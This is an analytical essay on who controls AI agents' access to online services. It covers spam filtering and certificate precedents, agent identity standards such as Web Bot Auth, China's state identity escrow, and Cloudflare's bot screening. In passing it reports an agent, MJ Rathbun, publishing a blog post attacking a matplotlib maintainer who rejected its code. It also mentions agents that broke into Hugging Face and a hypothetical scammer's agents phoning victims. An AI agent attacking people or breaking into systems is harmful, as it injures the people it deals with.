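Economies of scale in filtering probably helped the large providers grow. Reiley and Rao, in *The Economics of Spam*, say that these economies contributed to the concentration of email. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) argues that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo benefited from spam because their size gave them good filters. Nottingham describes a second route to concentration, in which defences against spam have made mail servers so complicated to run that many owners prefer to pay somebody else to do it.

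But people had other reasons to choose these companies. Gmail launched in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage, hundreds of times what Hotmail offered. Google and Microsoft now bundle business email with calendars, document editing and video calls. A company that wants the document software may take the email too, with little thought to spam filtering.

Convenience seems to explain much of the pattern among ordinary websites. In a random sample of .com domains, Liu and colleagues found that GoDaddy was the largest mail provider, with a 29.0% share, compared with Google's 9.4%. GoDaddy sells domain names and web hosting, so its customers can get a mailbox where they already have an account. But its share was falling, while Google's and Microsoft's were rising.

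Differences between countries also suggest that filtering only partly explains concentration. Seijsener (2025), in *From Diversity to Dominance*, found that the five largest mail hosts served 70.1% of Estonian domains but only 29.1% of Slovak ones. A local company led in each of the five European countries he studied. Web hosting varies too. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) reports that one provider hosts 60% of the top websites in Thailand, while none hosts more than 14% in Iran. Attackers and defensive technology do not differ nearly this much between countries, so language, politics and the history of local firms must matter too.

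The best evidence that security itself attracts customers comes from Proofpoint and Mimecast, which filter a client's mail and pass it on to the client's own provider. Both gained market share between 2017 and 2021, and free storage cannot explain their growth. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that 13% of the thousand most popular domains used one of two such services. An organisation can therefore use a small mailbox provider and still benefit from large-scale filtering, though it then depends on a large filtering company.

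Filtering probably contributed to email's concentration, but price and convenience may well have contributed more. The cause hardly matters to a small sender, who has to meet Google's filtering rules to reach its many mailboxes. A company whose browser or shopping site is popular for unrelated reasons could gain the same power over AI agents, even if its detectors were no better than anyone else's.

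### Free certificates and the browser makers

A secure website presents visitors with a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to the site's domain. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities and warns users away from a site whose certificate comes from anyone else.

Website owners used to pay for most certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in 2015, issues them free and automatically. The owner of a tiny site can now get a certificate in minutes, and browsers will accept it just as they accept a bank's. Hundreds of millions of websites use the service. But browsers accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates at first only because IdenTrust, an authority they already trusted, had vouched for it.

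Browser makers also kept the power to remove an authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which somebody then used to spy on internet users in Iran. The main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and within weeks it was bankrupt. In 2017 Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, after concluding that Symantec had failed to supervise how they were issued. That year Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor.

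Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities in the world, but its market share did not protect it, because its customers needed certificates that worked in Chrome and Google decided which ones did. Google had good grounds to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, since leaving a careless authority in place would have exposed users to more cases like DigiNotar. The consequences for website owners were fairly mild because they had time to get a replacement from another authority.

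### From email and certificates to agents

A developer can create a signing key for an agent and publish the public half at almost no cost. The history of certificates suggests that free credentials will help small developers prove their identity but will not get their agents admitted. Websites and network intermediaries will still decide whose signatures to accept, as browser makers do with certificates.

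Those operators may have more discretion than browser makers. A certificate for google.com that Google never requested is plainly false, and outsiders can confirm it. It is much harder to say whether an agent that checks 400 prices in a minute is abusing a shop or just being thorough.

Email is the closer precedent for reputation. A new agent, like a new mail server, has no record of good behaviour, so its developer may want to run it through an established company's service. Attackers have the same incentive. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers created thousands of accounts with well-known email providers, because mail from those providers passed authentication and came from a reputable domain. Google warns in its guidelines that senders who share an internet address also share its reputation. Honest customers of a popular agent service could likewise lose access because of other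 customers' misuse.

It is too early to tell whether the infrastructure for agents will become as concentrated as email. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) uses the Herfindahl index to measure concentration among the servers that provide AI agents with tools. Login requirements on some servers prevent part of the analysis, so protecting these servers also makes it harder for outsiders to see who controls them.

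The comparison with email is closest for errands such as paying a principal's bills, where the agent has to deal with a particular bank, just as an email has to reach a particular inbox. But wrongly blocked agents may be harder to notice than wrongly filtered emails. Gmail users can recover those emails from the spam folder, but a shop owner has no similar place to find the customers whose agents were blocked.

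## Agent identity: what is proved, and who vouches for it

A digital signature can show that an agent comes from OpenAI. A bank that receives a payment instruction from the agent also needs to know which customer the agent serves and whether that customer has allowed it to move money. The organiser of a public consultation may want to know that every response comes from a different person, and may not care which company made an agent.

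Different organisations can vouch for each of these facts:

| What the agent proves | Who issues the proof | Who can revoke it | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software or company it comes from | Usually the developer, using its own key | The developer, by withdrawing the key | That someone with the developer's key signed the request |
| Which principal it serves | A bank, employer, login provider or government that knows the principal | The same organisation | An account, or a legal name |
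| What it may do | The service that holds the account, with the principal's consent | The principal or the service | The permitted actions, and usually who permitted them |
| That a human stands behind it | A government, a biometrics company or another issuer | The issuer | Ideally, only that one real person is involved |

Each extra proof a website demands lets another organisation keep the agent out by refusing to issue the proof or revoking it.

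### Principals, permissions and people

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the link between an agent and its principal "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Somebody checks the principal's legal identity, as a bank does when it opens an account, and then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the website and disclose it if the agent did harm, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. This would protect the principal's privacy from the website, but the intermediary would still know who had sent the agent.

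Permission is a separate matter. If a customer gives an agent her password so that it can pay her electricity bill, the bank cannot tell its actions from hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation. The customer would log in herself and approve a limited permission, and the bank would issue the agent an access token that names both her and the agent. The bank could then refuse anything beyond the bill, and cancel the token without locking her out.

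Cancelling is harder when the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, which hands part of it to a third. In some systems, agents can create narrower tokens for one another without contacting the bank. If the customer then withdraws her consent, the cancellation may not reach the last agent in the chain. South describes this problem as largely unsolved, and suggests limiting the damage from a late cancellation by using tokens that work for only a fixed number of actions.

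A customer's permission does not oblige anyone to admit her agent. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* proposes that delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, while platforms determine where it may act. A shop could therefore turn away an agent that can prove a customer sent it to buy a kettle.

Proof that a human is behind an agent is useful when nobody knows whose agent it is. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that offered code to matplotlib, a popular charting program. When Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh could not find out who was running it.

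In 2024 DiResta and other researchers proposed "personhood credentials", which prove that someone is a real person without revealing her name. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, and she appears under a different pseudonym at each website, so the sites cannot combine their records of her. The credentials would make it much harder for one person to flood a consultation through a thousand agents. But they would not have told Shambaugh whom to blame, because they would not have identified the agent's principal.

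### How Web Bot Auth works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common way for agents to show which company they come from. The charter of its *Web Bot Auth* working group covers agents but not the people who use them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft of the method. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

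1. The developer generates a pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard address on its own website.
3. The agent signs its web requests with the secret key. With each request it sends the signature, the address of the directory, and a note of what the signature covers and when it expires.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It saves a copy of the directory for later requests.

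The signature has to cover the name of the site the agent is visiting, so that nobody can reuse it at a different site. If it covers little else, someone who copies the request can reuse the signature on other pages of the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and, for more protection, that agents sign the exact page as well.

A valid signature does not prove that the agent's task is legitimate, or even that the developer sent the agent. If a thief copies the secret key, the developer can delete the matching public key from its directory, but a website may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until its saved copy of the directory expires, which could take a day in the draft's example.

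Nobody has to approve any of these steps. A student who builds a shopping agent can sign its requests just as OpenAI does, as long as she has a website with a valid certificate, which Let's Encrypt issues for free. Cloudflare can ignore her key but cannot revoke it.

Signatures could even help small developers. Websites often recognise agents by their internet addresses, and Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that this puts agents on rented cloud machines at a disadvantage. If the student's hosting company changes her agent's address, the agent loses any reputation it has built up, but her signature would stay the same wherever the agent ran.

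### The list of accepted keys

Suppose the student's agent visits the kettle shop with a valid signature. The shop can recognise the agent if it comes back, but the shop has never heard of the student and has no particular reason to trust her.

The shop cannot infer much from the student's clean record, because a developer whose agent misbehaves can buy a new domain for a few dollars and start again. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the method for honest developers who want websites to recognise them. But because developers can switch domains, blocklists are less useful against determined offenders, which gives shops a reason to prefer allowlists. The student then needs somebody to add her to an allowlist.

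Gatekeeping power therefore comes from controlling the list. If most shops rely on Cloudflare's allowlist, Cloudflare can block the student's agent from most shops even if her key is still valid.

Anyone can publish a competing list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file in which a developer describes an agent's purpose, keys and expected request rate. A list could link to these files, so it would be easy to compile. Persuading shops to use it would be harder, because they want someone to have checked that agents behave as their developers claim. A newcomer lacks the traffic data that a large network intermediary can use to check this.

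The working group does not plan to govern these lists, since its charter puts "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots" out of scope. An earlier *DRAFT Charter* said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter is weaker and only has the group "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The change probably matters little to the student, because Cloudflare's list would have been outside the standard under either wording.

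Nottingham records the objections to the project without taking sides. Some people fear that websites will require every bot to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new bots and could push some markets towards centralisation. At an IETF meeting, someone argued that the proposals would favour well-resourced organisations. Meunier and Major respond to part of this worry by stating that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender. But they let each website decide how to treat unsigned agents, and a shop tired of bots may find it simpler to refuse them all.

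### Proposals for fuller IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one session with one user. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the system's safety documentation, its past incidents and any other agents the instance had created.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent starts several others, through different AI companies, to telephone victims. If the phone company required IDs, investigators could follow the links from any one call back to the original agent, then use the records of that agent's AI company to find the scammer. The police might still trace the calls through internet addresses without IDs, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs could save time.

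They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Services could slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them. This would threaten small developers much less than a universal ID requirement. It would not protect everyone equally, since a slow connection barely affects an agent buying one kettle but may seriously hinder one that archives thousands of pages.

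An ID could also carry certificates in which an auditor vouches for, say, how an agent handles private data. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the firms they certify. The privacy company TRUSTe, for example, often failed to check the websites it gave its seal to. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from buying it.

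Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so even a careful certifier who proves what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties identity about as tightly as possible, to the operator's biometrics and the agent's exact program code. This could stop someone from secretly substituting different code, but a hobbyist who revises her program every evening might have to establish a new identity each time.

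The most ambitious proposal, in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), would use company law to create "A-corps", companies that AI agents run and humans own. An A-corp could hold property and make contracts, but the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Since every A-corp would need an identifiable human owner, a victim could trace a harmful action to a person. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and turn to legal mandates.

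Compulsory registration would give the registrar a lot of power if it could choose among applicants. In the early nineteenth century, American state legislatures mostly granted corporate charters one at a time, and could favour their friends. General incorporation laws later let anyone who filed the right papers form a company. A registrar of A-corps that followed the same rule would have little discretion over whom it registered, though the state would still have a list of everyone who owned an A-corp.

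### Objections to compulsory IDs

Critics worry most about surveillance. *Critique and Extension of the “IDs for AI Systems” proposal*, a blog post signed “Andrey”, argues that an ID provider could confirm an agent's safety only by learning everything the agent knows and everything its user has asked it to do. That could include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. In an authoritarian country, the provider would become a powerful instrument of surveillance.

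This objection is too pessimistic about IDs in general, because an ID can leave out the user's tasks, but it is fair for some kinds of certificate. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could certify that nobody has hijacked an agent, but acknowledge that the auditor would see the agent's whole history of interactions. They also accept that governments could force AI companies to reveal who is behind an ID.

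Even an ID that contained almost no information could be used to control people. If a permanent number followed a person's agents everywhere, websites could combine their records of her. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, wants to link agents to responsible humans but warns against global identifiers for this reason. A government could also shut out all her agents at once by ordering the ID revoked, or by revoking it directly if it kept the registry itself, as China's government does. That would be a severe punishment for someone who relies on agents for banking, travel and messages.

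Chan and colleagues warn that compulsory IDs could also unintentionally lock people who run their own agents out of services, or force them to use an AI company's system. They suggest issuing IDs through a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt. That would let these people get an ID, but somebody else would still decide whether to accept it, as with certificates.

A free service does not help people who cannot safely give their names or who have no documents. In 2025, Chan and colleagues noted that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Biometrics avoid the need for documents, but DiResta points out that manual work can wear down fingerprints and that failed checks in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations.

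Websites might restrict agents even if nobody required IDs. They already block troublesome internet addresses, and Nottingham observes that this also shuts out other users of those addresses, who do not learn why or what to do about it. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, expects that platforms unable to tell good agents from bad ones will put more of their content behind paywalls and logins. For the student with the shopping agent, an ID requirement could be better than blocked addresses or more paywalls and logins.

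However, the security benefits of IDs are hard to separate from the exclusion. Attackers will not identify themselves voluntarily, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have gained nothing by signing their requests. A voluntary ID mainly helps websites recognise agents whose operators want them to be recognised. To keep attackers out, a website has to refuse or restrict all agents without IDs, including those used by hobbyists and whistleblowers.

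### Whether the gatekeeper can be removed

One response is to make credentials portable, so that an agent can take its reputation from one platform to another. Srinivasan describes credentials based on cryptocurrency wallets, in which an agent proves that it controls a secret key and builds a record under that key, such as 10,000 transactions without a violation. Companies don't issue the key, so they can't take it away.

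Portable credentials would remove the issuer as a gatekeeper and let a developer leave a platform without starting over. But someone who owns several agents could easily fake a record of 10,000 transactions by having them trade with each other. Websites would need a company to tell real records from fake ones, and that company could exclude agents much as the keeper of an allowlist can. A developer who lost the secret key might also find that nobody could restore it.

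Another response is to have several competing issuers. DiResta supports this for personhood credentials, and warns that a "personhood oligopoly" could otherwise control access to economic and civic life. If the issuers made mistakes independently, those mistakes would rarely coincide, as with the four firms' separate blocklists. For example, if three issuers each wrongly rejected 2% of people, about eight people in a million would be unable to get any credential.

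The drawback is that one person can now collect three credentials and answer a consultation three times, though that is a much smaller nuisance than one person answering through a thousand agents. The advantage also depends on the issuers using different methods, such as documents, biometrics and vouching by other users, because three issuers that all ask for a passport will reject mostly the same people.

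The website also has to accept all three issuers, and it may have good reasons not to. DiResta reports that the founder of one issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted in leaked audio that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million IDs as human. Somebody has to remove careless issuers from the list of accepted ones, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. Competition moves the final decision from the issuers to whoever chooses among them. It still helps a person whom one issuer has wrongly rejected, because she can apply to another.

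The remaining response is to require IDs only for risky actions or powerful principals. Chan and colleagues would focus the requirement on large payments and contact with people, while *Critique and Extension of the "IDs for AI Systems" proposal* would require IDs from business and government agents but not personal ones. Srinivasan wants exemptions for small developers. Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey that DiResta helped conduct, more than 75% said they would use enhanced credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would for social media.

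Narrow duties do the most to remove the gatekeeper, because an agent needs no approval for anything they don't cover. The student's agent could compare kettle prices without an ID. The gatekeeper remains where the duties apply, but banks already have to identify their customers, so requiring an ID for a large transfer would add fairly little to the banks' power.

Narrow duties may expand, though. The US government introduced the Social Security number in 1936 to keep records for a single programme, and the card carried a notice not to use it for identification. According to DiResta, a presidential order extended the number to new federal record systems in 1943, the tax authorities adopted it in 1962, and banks had to collect it from 1970. Private companies began using it because it was convenient.

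A law that requires IDs only for large payments also doesn't stop a shop from demanding an ID before showing an agent the price of a kettle. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to Otsuka and colleagues, so American websites can mostly set their own requirements. To protect the student, legislators would have to limit what websites may demand, or make them accept a less revealing proof where one is enough. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an early technical draft, explores how bots might authenticate without identifying themselves.

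## State-run agent registries: the Chinese case

China has the most developed state scheme for identifying AI agents. Its government has published guidelines and technical standards, and state bodies have built a system that links an agent to a person whose identity the police ministry has checked. A state registry could shift some power over developers from companies such as Cloudflare to officials.

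### What the rules require

The policy began in May 2026 with joint guidelines from three central agencies: the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning (Yang, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*, 2026).

The guidelines only direct officials to "explore" platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers and compliance certificates, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. They set firmer rules for sensitive sectors, where regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and platforms' own rules.

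In June the national standards agency released the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven documents on how agents identify themselves, find one another and work together. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the identity scheme. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and issues a unique code and credentials. The scheme also covers suspending and revoking them. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

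The series is only guidance for now. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies and standards bodies, reports that the agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after testing them with pilot organisations. Every agent operating in China might then need a code. Just over 2,000 agents in key industries received the first batch of codes in July, according to the business news service 第一财经 in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

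The rule that comes closest to compulsory identification is a ministry notice of 6 November, which covers phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. Manufacturers need a network access permit for these devices, and to get one they must now test how the agent works with the device and assess the risk of fraud. The newspaper 每日经济新闻 reports in *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) that agents on these devices "should refer to" the GB/Z 185 series in adopting a unique code. This wording does not make the standard compulsory, but a manufacturer waiting for its permit is unlikely to refuse to follow it.

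The notice also gives private companies some control over agents. Xinhua reporter 周 (2026) writes in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the ministry wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. The developer of a large app could use that declaration to shut out every phone maker's agent, whatever code the agent carried.

None of these documents requires a student who writes a shopping agent on her own laptop to register it. But most people will probably use the agent that comes with their phone, so the device rules could spread identity codes widely without placing any duty on individuals.

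### One purchase, from registration to a name

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, which hides a person's name from businesses but lets the state recover it. This is a form of identity escrow, in which someone holds an identity and releases it only under set conditions.

Yifan He, one of the paper's four authors, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other three work at state bodies that take part in it. Because the authors are involved in the system and no one outside it can inspect it, the paper's admissions of weakness are more persuasive than its claims of success.

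Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy a kettle from a Chinese shop that deals only with agents bound to a verified person.

1. She opens an application from the State Information Center, a public institution under the economic planning agency. It sends her to the police ministry's online identity service, which checks her face. The service tells the Center that she is a verified person and gives it a reference number for her, but not her name.
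2. The Center issues her a digital identifier, and she installs its connector program on her own device. Her agent generates a secret key and a public key. The Center registers the public key and issues a credential that ties it to her identifier.
3. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
4. When the agent orders the kettle, the connector generates a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The shop checks the proof and keeps a record of it. The agent can also sign the order, so that the shop can later show which agent placed it.
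5. Suppose the agent paid with a stolen card. The shop cannot find out whose agent it was, so it reports the fraud. A legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number behind the agent.
6. The authority then orders the police ministry's service to say whose number it is.

He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding", because neither agency has enough information to name the customer by itself:

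| Organisation | What it knows |
|---|---|
| The shop | The agent's address, what it did at the shop, and that a verified person is behind it |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's address, public key and current location online |
| State Information Center | The reference number and every agent linked to it, but no name |
| Police ministry's identity service | The reference number and the customer's name, but no agents |
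| The legal authority, after a trace | The agent and the customer's name |

The customer goes through the identity check only once. Each further agent needs its own key and credential, unless it is a sub-agent that works through the same connector and shares its parent's key. A trace can then identify the customer but not which of her agents acted. Companies prove their identity through the state's register of organisations instead.

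He and colleagues defend the system by arguing that a victim needs somebody to hold responsible. Monitoring may show exactly what an agent did, and a bad reputation may warn others, but neither gives the victim someone to sue. This is a good argument for some way to trace agents that can cause serious losses.

But a trace may correctly identify the registrant and still lead to a person who had little to do with the fraud, because a fraudster can pay or threaten somebody else into registering. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, since real-name systems have always produced one. One recruit can pass the face check and then lend her identity to any number of agents. The system is therefore likely to work better against careless or impulsive offenders than against organised crime.

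### The planned launch

In a July paper, He and colleagues wrote that the system had been built and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no launch announcement and no new version of the paper with operating figures.

They had promised to report how many agents people registered, how much misuse the operators saw and how often the authorities traced someone, though government secrecy rules might limit some figures to rough ranges. They also promised not to present a low number of traces as a success, because it could mean that few people used the system. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards work.

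The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has opened another state-linked network, which registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find one another. The academy began trials in Beijing and extended them to Xiamen on 18 September. In October, 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reported that companies, universities and individual developers could apply to join.

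Li Bingqi, one of the academy's research directors, describes the network as both a practical necessity and a way to strengthen China's ability to make the rules for a new kind of internet (厦门日报, *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*, 2026).

If services accepted either network, a developer rejected by one could apply to the other. But both answer to the central government, so a developer who has offended the government may gain little from the choice.

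### What platforms lose

The best feature of the State Information Center's system is that it keeps names away from businesses, so they can't leak or sell them. The Center's database holds records of agents and the police ministry's service holds names, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not link agents to people. Some other proposals would have a single trusted intermediary keep all of these links, and one break-in there could expose them all.

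The system also takes away platforms' power to ban a person. If a marketplace blocks the customer's agent, she can link a new one and return the same day, and the marketplace cannot connect the two. He et al. admit that this makes it harder for platforms to deal with repeat offenders. An honest customer who was blocked unfairly gets the same fresh start as a fraudster.

Platforms can still refuse a particular agent, or all agents, for any reason. Each agent also has the same address everywhere, so services that pooled their records could follow it from site to site. If an agent booked one household's dentist and school appointments, those services would soon be able to work out whose it was without looking up a name.

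Under this system, only the registry can ban a person from using agents. The State Information Center can revoke the credentials behind a person's reference number, and services will then reject that person's agents the next time the agents have to prove they are bound. The Center can do this without knowing the person's name, so He and colleagues call it "a pseudonymous kill switch over a principal's agents".

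The Center is supposed to act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, although it is technically able to act alone. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may make requests, whether a ban cancels existing credentials or only blocks new ones, or how someone could appeal. They also do not know whether anyone will publish figures on the use of bans.

Where services require this credential, the power to revoke it raises concern on all three tests for gatekeeping power. The customer cannot get the credential elsewhere, the grounds for revoking it are open-ended, and there is no known way to appeal. If Cloudflare removes a developer from its list, the developer can still ask individual websites to make an exception. A Chinese shop could also make an exception, but only if it was willing to do business without the credential.

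### Two agencies of one state

Only law and procedure separate the two agencies. The system has no mathematical barrier to stop an official from combining their records and no technical control to block an improper order. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the system's main limitation is that a state could compel both agencies.

The police may need even less outside help than the paper's description suggests. The system allows law-enforcement authorities to trace agents, and the police ministry already runs the service that holds the names. Police investigators would need another agency only for the reference number.

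Abuse would also be hard to discover afterwards. Each agency may log its own part of a trace, but nobody can currently match the two logs, because doing so would reveal to them the connection that the system is meant to hide. If officials traced 500 journalists' agents, the State Information Center might have a record of releasing 500 reference numbers, and the police ministry a record of looking up 500. Neither agency would notify the journalists. He et al. propose an independent oversight body and published statistics as reforms that the system still needs.

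Another weakness is that all of a customer's agents share one reference number, so the Center can link the agent that buys her groceries and the one that reads her medical letters in a single profile. A single order to the police ministry's service would then reveal her name. The designers could have given each agent its own number, which would have prevented this linking but made it harder to trace or revoke several agents at once.

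The traces that He and colleagues describe all begin with an agent, but the permanent number also makes it possible to begin with a person's name. If the police ministry looked up a critic's reference number and passed it to the Center, the Center could identify all her agents and shut them out together. The structure of the records does not prevent this, though the rules may forbid it.

Computer scientists have long objected to systems that guarantee governments access to private information. One objection is that such systems create a single tempting target for thieves. Splitting the records addresses this well. Another is that building the access makes governments everywhere more likely to expect it, and He et al. accept that their design does not solve this problem.

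A fair assessment also compares the system with existing Chinese law, which already makes many online services collect their users' real identities. The police can therefore often find an agent's owner by asking a platform. The new system instead hides the customer's name from the platform and adds a step for the police. It adds to the state's power mainly by creating a central record of which agents belong together and a single place from which to cut them all off.

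### How voluntary binding is

No Chinese law requires anyone to bind an agent through this system, according to He and colleagues, and people may run unbound agents. But services may demand the credential, and the pressure to get one will grow as more of them do.

Suppose an agent must use five services to complete an errand, and each service decides independently whether to require binding. If one service in ten requires it, an unbound agent has a 0.9⁵ chance of finishing the errand, or about 59%. If half require it, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Binding would then still be voluntary, but, much like a bank account, it would be hard to do without.

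Services have their own reasons to require registration. A shop that cannot ban a dishonest customer will want to know that the police can at least find her. Registration offers that reassurance without requiring the shop to store her personal data, so it is easier to justify than asking for her name. Because the system protects privacy, more services could decide to require it.

Anyone whom the face check wrongly rejects cannot bind an agent, and He and colleagues cannot say what recourse the police ministry's service offers. They note that face recognition has failed more often for some demographic groups than for others. A voluntary credential does little harm to people who cannot get it while few services ask for it, but it could exclude them from much of online life if most services did.

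### The deciding question

He and colleagues compare their system with two other ways to make agents accountable. In the user-held model, people keep their credentials in a digital wallet, such as the European Union's identity wallet, and decide what to reveal each time. The customer could prove that she is an adult without giving the shop her name. This protects her better against the state, but a fraudster can refuse to identify himself. It may also be impractical to ask a person for permission for each of the thousands of decisions her agent makes.

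A wallet does not guarantee privacy from the state either. Under EU law, credential issuers need permission to track how people use their credentials. But He and colleagues point out that current formats show the same issuer signature each time a credential is used. An issuer that got hold of a shop's records could recognise its signature and link the purchase to the customer.

The cryptographic threshold model splits the key that identifies a customer among several organisations, making identification mathematically impossible unless enough of them cooperate. If any three of five organisations can identify the customer, a government that controls only two needs the consent of at least one other. The model offers little protection if the government appoints all five. Legitimate traces also fail when too few organisations are available.

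He and colleagues concede that the threshold model prevents abuse best of the three. They did not use it because the police ministry's service already returned anonymous reference numbers, and switching to a threshold model would have meant rebuilding the national identity service. This explains why the operators chose the weaker design, but it does not reduce the risk of abuse by the state.

They favour state escrow when private companies pose a greater threat than the state to the person behind the agent, because escrow hides the person's name from companies. When the state is the greater threat, they favour user-held credentials. In either case, their answer is "do not deploy escrow here" where nobody can show that courts effectively restrain the authority that traces people.

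He and colleagues decline to say whether China meets this condition, saying that the question needs a legal analysis beyond their expertise. But their own rule requires someone to show that the courts are an effective restraint, and they offer no such evidence for a system they have already built. The general evidence suggests that Chinese courts are not an effective restraint, since they operate under the leadership of the Communist Party and the police can approve most of their own searches without a judge.

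The best arrangement may also differ between people in the same country. A shopkeeper may worry most about a marketplace that could use her sales data to compete with her, and state escrow might suit her. A user-held wallet would be better for a journalist, who may worry most about the police. While binding remains optional, the journalist can stay out, though she loses some convenience. If most services require it, she has to accept state escrow.

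The choice also has consequences abroad. Countries have no agreements yet to recognise one another's agent identities. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups. A Chinese shop would then have a reason to turn away a French customer's agent that it could not trace.

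## Screening by network intermediaries

Most countries have no state registry of agents, but a private company often decides whether an agent reaches an online shop. Cloudflare is the largest such company. In August 2026, 24.7% of all websites used its reverse proxy, the service that filters their traffic, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare*. That was up from 20.9% at the end of 2025, when the next largest service, Amazon CloudFront, had 1.6% (W3Techs, *Usage statistics and market shares of reverse proxy services*, 2025).

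Cloudflare's share of all websites is a better guide to how often an agent will meet Cloudflare than the 84.4% that critics often cite, which is its share of websites with a known reverse proxy. About three-quarters of all websites had no known reverse proxy at the end of 2025. Popular sites are also more likely to use a competitor. In March 2026, Cloudflare's share of websites with a known reverse proxy was 82.4% overall but 63.4% among the top 1,000, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as reverse proxy service broken down by ranking* (2026).

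### How Cloudflare sorts visitors

Suppose the student sends her shopping agent to a shop that pays for Cloudflare's Bot Management service. Cloudflare gives each request a bot score from 1 (probably sent by software) to 99 (probably sent by a person). It calculates the score using rules for known kinds of bot, a machine-learning model and a system that looks for unusual traffic. Any request that this last system flags gets a score of 2, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*. The shop can then block, for example, every request that scores below 30.

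The score does not help the student, because her agent is software and may score as low as a thief's, however honest it is. It needs an exception, which it can get by joining Cloudflare's allowlist of honest, well-behaved bots, the company's word for all automated visitors, including agents. Cloudflare calls the bots on this list Verified bots. Good behaviour includes obeying robots.txt, making requests at a reasonable rate and not evading website owners' preferences.

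Cloudflare also keeps lists of visitors to block. In August 2024 it made its AI bot block a managed rule, so website owners turn the rule on and Cloudflare decides which bots it covers. An owner who turned it on that month may now be blocking bots that did not exist then.

In July 2026, Cloudflare gave site owners separate settings for search crawlers (which index pages), training crawlers (which collect material for AI models), and agents, as Lee and Becker describe in the company's announcement, *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare used to admit verified bots by default, but now it admits them only if the owner's setting for their category allows it. Lee and Becker add that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, though this probably applies only where an owner has turned on one of its bot-blocking tools.

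Cloudflare's choice of category can therefore matter as much as its decision to verify a bot. The student's agent compares kettle prices for a customer, so Cloudflare could list it as an agent or under "data collection", a category that includes price scraping and that a shop is much more likely to refuse. Cloudflare reserves the right to change a bot's category if the bot's documentation and behaviour do not match the developer's application.

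### The signed agents programme

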